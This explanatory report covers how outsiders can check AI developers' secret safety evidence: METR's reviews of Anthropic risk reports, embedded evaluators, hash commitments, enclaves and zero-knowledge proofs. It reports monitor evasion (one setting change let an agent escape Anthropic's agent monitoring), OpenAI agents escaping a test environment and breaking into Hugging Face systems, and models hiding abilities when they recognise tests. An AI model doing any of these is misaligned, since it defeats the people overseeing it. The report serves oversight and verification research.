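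METR judged the redactions on four criteria: their scope, the stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. The redactions were small, and Anthropic had marked each one in place. They covered details such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ between generations. METR agreed that the reasons, misuse and commercial sensitivity, were genuine. The only redactions that mattered to its assessment were estimates of how much more computing had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into earlier models, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold these, but could not verify the computing estimates.

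METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that the model might reason towards harmful goals "instinctively", without writing anything suspicious, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. An earlier version of the review contained six significant and 17 minor objections. The final version contained three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response.

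METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions, labelling four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found the labels broadly accurate, but thought that the public safety label should also mention operational security, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Ordinary readers can't make this check, which partly addresses the problem that whoever holds the evidence can give one reason for secrecy to hide another.

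The main disagreement this time was about *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. METR thought this could weaken Anthropic's evidence that the model had no dangerous goals. METR also criticised Anthropic's use of a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. Anthropic's public system card included that detail, so a careful reader could have raised the same objection without special access.

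The 2026 review also shows what readers still have to take on trust. METR dropped some objections after Anthropic explained things privately, so readers know that METR was satisfied but often not why. Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review's publication. It had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wants the company's rights in future reviews to be limited to redactions. METR (2026) published its reviews of both the original report and the updated one, and recommends the original review. Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant and six minor objections, which are listed in an appendix to the later review.

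A third review, in May 2026, shows why a panel should not quote only an attester's conclusion, which can mislead even when quoted accurately. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one.

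Developers can also describe an outsider's work in their own words. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the model remains well below the company's human engineers at AI research, and that METR's external testing "was consistent with this conclusion". Readers can't tell from that sentence what METR tested or how strongly its results supported the claim. The panel should cite the outsider's own statement, or treat the claim as the developer's.

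### When Anthropic has to allow a review

The 2025 review was practice for possible obligations under Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains such an obligation, but the version in effect since July requires an outside review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its responsible scaling officer, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company, can each make that judgement.

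A report with a heavily redacted chapter on biological weapons would therefore not need an outside review if none of the models it covers had crossed the threshold for AI research. This is a serious gap for an assessment body, which will probably need the most help with biological evidence. None of METR's three reviews covers biological evidence either. After examining Anthropic's judgement on the chemical and biological risks of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR encouraged the company to develop new tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments.

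The terms of a mandatory review are fairly good. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They receive everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or keep its legal rights. They judge the redactions on the same four criteria that METR used, and may publish criticism of both the report and Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. METR's first review took about ten weeks, but it drafted its second in two weeks.

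Reviewers may not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. In 2025, some of the redactions that mattered most to METR covered details of this kind, so readers may often have to take a reviewer's word on the facts that most affect the conclusion.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review when none is mandatory, a power Anthropic gave it in April 2026. The trust had not done so for the company's August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). GovAI welcomed the risk reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its analysis of the policy's February rewrite, but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

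### Evaluators inside the company

A document reviewer sees mostly what the developer's staff chose to write down. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with much the same access as an employee, so she can test systems herself, question the people who run them and compare their answers with the records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases.

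In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The monitoring covered only activity that carried a particular program's label, so changing a single setting let an agent avoid it. Anthropic fixed another flaw within 24 hours of hearing about it. METR thought some of the vulnerabilities would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so a document review would probably have missed them.

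The second case, at OpenAI, shows that working inside a company doesn't guarantee good access. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

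Charnock and colleagues set out four options for what evaluators might publish:

| What evaluators publish | What readers learn | What readers still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that a review took place | Everything |
| A statement that a review took place | The company, purpose and dates | All the findings |
| A summary report | The scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Most of the supporting evidence |
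| A detailed report | The methods, evidence and reasoning as well | Redacted passages |

They warn that a bare statement can create "a false sense of security", because people may take a company's participation as proof that its practices are good. For example, an evaluator might find that the monitoring missed half of the company's agents, while the public learns only that she visited in March.

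Some agreements might also include an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings as long as the evaluators can still disclose the review's purpose and dates. This might persuade more companies to take part, but when the findings are bad, the public could get only a bare statement of that purpose and those dates instead of the promised report. Suppose 20 of 100 reviews produce bad findings, and developers block 15 of those and 5 of the other 80. Three-quarters of the bare statements would then conceal bad findings. An assessment body should therefore never count a bare statement as evidence of safety.

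In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Developers could stretch the commercial exception to cover bad safety findings, since these may well drive customers away. Charnock and colleagues would therefore let evaluators keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affects their conclusions, so that readers would at least know if something important was missing.

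Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with ongoing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access, while the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support. Both completed assessments predate these promises, and their terms were looser than Amodei's limit. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms. METR's later report, which included its findings from Anthropic, omits some supporting context without marking each omission. The limit has not yet been tested by a finding that a company would much rather not publish.

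Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. The US nuclear regulator similarly keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. But evaluators who stay for years may grow close to the staff or hope for a job there, so the agreement could require them to rotate and to wait before joining a company they have assessed. The proposed assessments focus on how developers control their own AI agents, so an assessment body that wants a biological test examined would have to ask for a wider scope.

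### Hash commitments

A hash function is a public formula that turns any file into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the file, or find two files with the same code. A developer can use this to commit to a document without showing it:

1. It adds a long random string to the finished document.
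2. It runs the combined file through a hash function, such as SHA-3.
3. It publishes the code somewhere it can't later edit, and keeps the document and the string.
4. When secrecy is no longer necessary, it publishes both, and anyone can recalculate the code and compare.

If *m* is the document, *r* the random string and *H* the hash function, the published code is *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*).

The random string stops people from guessing the document's contents. Suppose the document contains only the sentence "The model scored 30%". Without the string, anyone could hash the same sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which of the 101 codes matched. With a random string of 256 bits, they would also have to guess which of 2²⁵⁶ possible strings was used. To cheat by swapping the document for another with the same 256-bit code, the developer would need roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about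 ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

Anthropic used this method in April 2026, when it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws (technical report: Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*; summarised in Artificial Intelligence Pulse, 2026). Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so Anthropic published SHA-3 hashes for some of the rest and promised to replace them with links to the hashed documents. Anthropic wrote in *Securing critical software for the AI era* that it would reveal the specifics once a fix was in place. It is uncertain how many it has revealed since, but anyone can count them, because Anthropic should have replaced the hash with a link in each case.

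A matching hash proves that the document existed when the developer published the hash and has not changed since, but not that the document is true. Anthropic could have hashed a report that mistakenly described a nonexistent flaw, and the hash would still match.

A developer could also cheat by committing to two contradictory documents, one reporting that the model passed a test and one that it failed, and later opening only the one that suits it. To prevent this, it should say in advance how many commitments it is making and what each one is about, and open them all by a set date. If it leaves some closed, the panel can ask why. If someone loses the random string, or saves the file in a newer program that changes it slightly, the code would never match, even though nobody had cheated.

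A method for making a pathogen may never be safe to publish, but a hash of the file describing it can still help someone who is allowed to read that file. A panel member who visits a reading room in 2029 could confirm that the file she is shown is the one the developer committed to in 2027. Attesters could also use hashes to check large collections by sampling. Suppose the developer commits to a separate hash for the transcript of each of the 80 answers, and has misreported the scores of eight. Because of the hashes, it can't replace the bad transcripts after hearing which ones an attester has chosen. If she picks 10 transcripts at random and grades them correctly, she has a 67% chance of seeing at least one of the eight, and with 20 transcripts the chance is 91%.

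### Running a secret test on a secret model

A government institute may not want a developer to see its test questions, because the developer could train the next model on them. The developer, in turn, won't hand over its model. A *secure enclave* can let them run the test anyway. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The test works like this:

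1. The institute and the developer agree on a program that will run the test, and both inspect it.
2. They load the program into the enclave, and the chip issues a signed certificate containing the program's hash.
3. Each side checks the certificate. The developer then supplies its encrypted model, and the institute supplies its encrypted questions and answer key.
4. The program runs the test, releases only the agreed result, such as the total score, and deletes everything else.

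If the hardware works, the certificate proves that the agreed program produced the score from that model and those questions, but not that the developer supplied the model it sells. The developer could publish a hash of the model in advance, but someone would still have to check that its customers use the same one. The method works best for multiple-choice tests, because people can't grade long answers inside an enclave without reading them.

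Running a model in an enclave slows it only modestly. In a 2024 benchmark, the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype called Attestable Audits, which ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside an enclave. The prototype shows that the procedure is possible, but because anyone can download Llama, it doesn't show that a developer would trust the procedure with its most valuable model.

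Enclaves also depend on the chip's keys staying secret. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with these keys could forge the certificates. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the test runs in its own data centre. Keeping the machine with a third party that neither side controls would be safer.

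*Zero-knowledge proofs* remove the need to trust the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model, much like a hash. It then runs the model on a question and produces an answer, along with a mathematical proof that the committed model gave it. The proof reveals nothing else about the model, and anyone can check it at any time. A false proof has a negligible chance of passing. But the developer normally has to see the question to run the model, so the institute can keep its questions secret only until the test begins.

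These proofs are still slow to produce. zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. zkGPT, a 2025 system, took less than 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. At 15 minutes per answer, the 80 questions about pathogens would take 20 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, the same questions would take almost three months for a model 100 times larger. For now, a developer could more realistically prove a few answers that the institute picks at random.

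Neither technique can show whether the questions were good or whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. They also can't cover an uplift trial with human participants, because the important events happen at a laboratory bench.

### A second test by another institute

A second institute can also check a secret test by writing its own questions, testing the same model and reaching its own conclusion. Both institutes first publish hashes of their conclusions, so that neither can adjust its answer to match the other's. They then reveal the conclusions together, and neither has to show the other its questions.

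Comparing conclusions makes more sense than comparing scores, since two secret tests may differ in difficulty. Scores can differ even on the same public test. Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations reported results for the same measure, the results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Most of those tests don't concern weapons, but choices such as how to prompt the model affect dangerous capability tests too.

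As with several tests by one company, agreement between two institutes is strong evidence only if their tests are unlikely to share a flaw. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that each institute's test catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If one institute clears the model, the chance falls to about 8%. If a second institute clears it with an independent test, the chance falls to about 3%. But if both institutes unknowingly bought the same questions from the same contractor and ran them in the same way, the chance stays at about 8% after the second result.

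This could easily happen in biology, where few people can write realistic questions about dangerous pathogens. The institutes might also use the same graders, or the developer might give them the same version of the model and the same advice on how to test it. Even completely different questions won't help if the model recognises that both are tests and hides its abilities, which is a version of METR's concern about evaluation awareness.

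Secrecy makes the overlap harder to notice, because neither institute can see what the other is using. They could add the same secret string to every question, hash each one and count how many hashes match. This would find identical questions but miss any that a contractor had reworded. It would be more useful to publish the contractors' names, the number of graders who worked on both tests and the version of the model each institute received. None of this would help an attacker. If the same contractor wrote both sets of questions, the panel should treat the two results as little more than one result.

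Disagreement between institutes can be more informative than agreement, even when their tests overlap. If one institute flags the model and the other clears it, either at least one is wrong or they have set different thresholds, and an attester with access to both tests could find out which. Agreement between institutes in rival countries would be especially convincing, since they are less likely to share contractors or political motives. However, a developer is less likely to give both of them access.

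The panel will usually need to combine several of these methods. For the 80 questions about pathogens, the developer could publish hashes of the questions and transcripts, an attester could judge the questions and grade a random sample of answers, and a second institute could run its own test.

| Method | Was the evidence real? | Was it unaltered? | Was the method sound? | Does the conclusion follow? |
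|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Probably, for what the attester saw | Only if she can compare it with an earlier copy or hash | Yes, as far as her skill and access allow | Yes, in her judgement |
| Embedded evaluator | Yes, for the systems she tests herself | Partly, by comparing records with working systems | Yes, within the agreed scope | Yes, if the developer can't block her findings |
| Hash commitment | No | Yes, from the date of publication | No | No |
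| Secure enclave | Yes, for the score, if the hardware is secure | Yes, during the test | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for each answer it covers | Yes, for the committed model and its answers | No | No |
| Independent repetition | Indirectly, if the second result is similar | No | Partly, if the two tests share no flaw | Partly, because a second team reaches its own conclusion |
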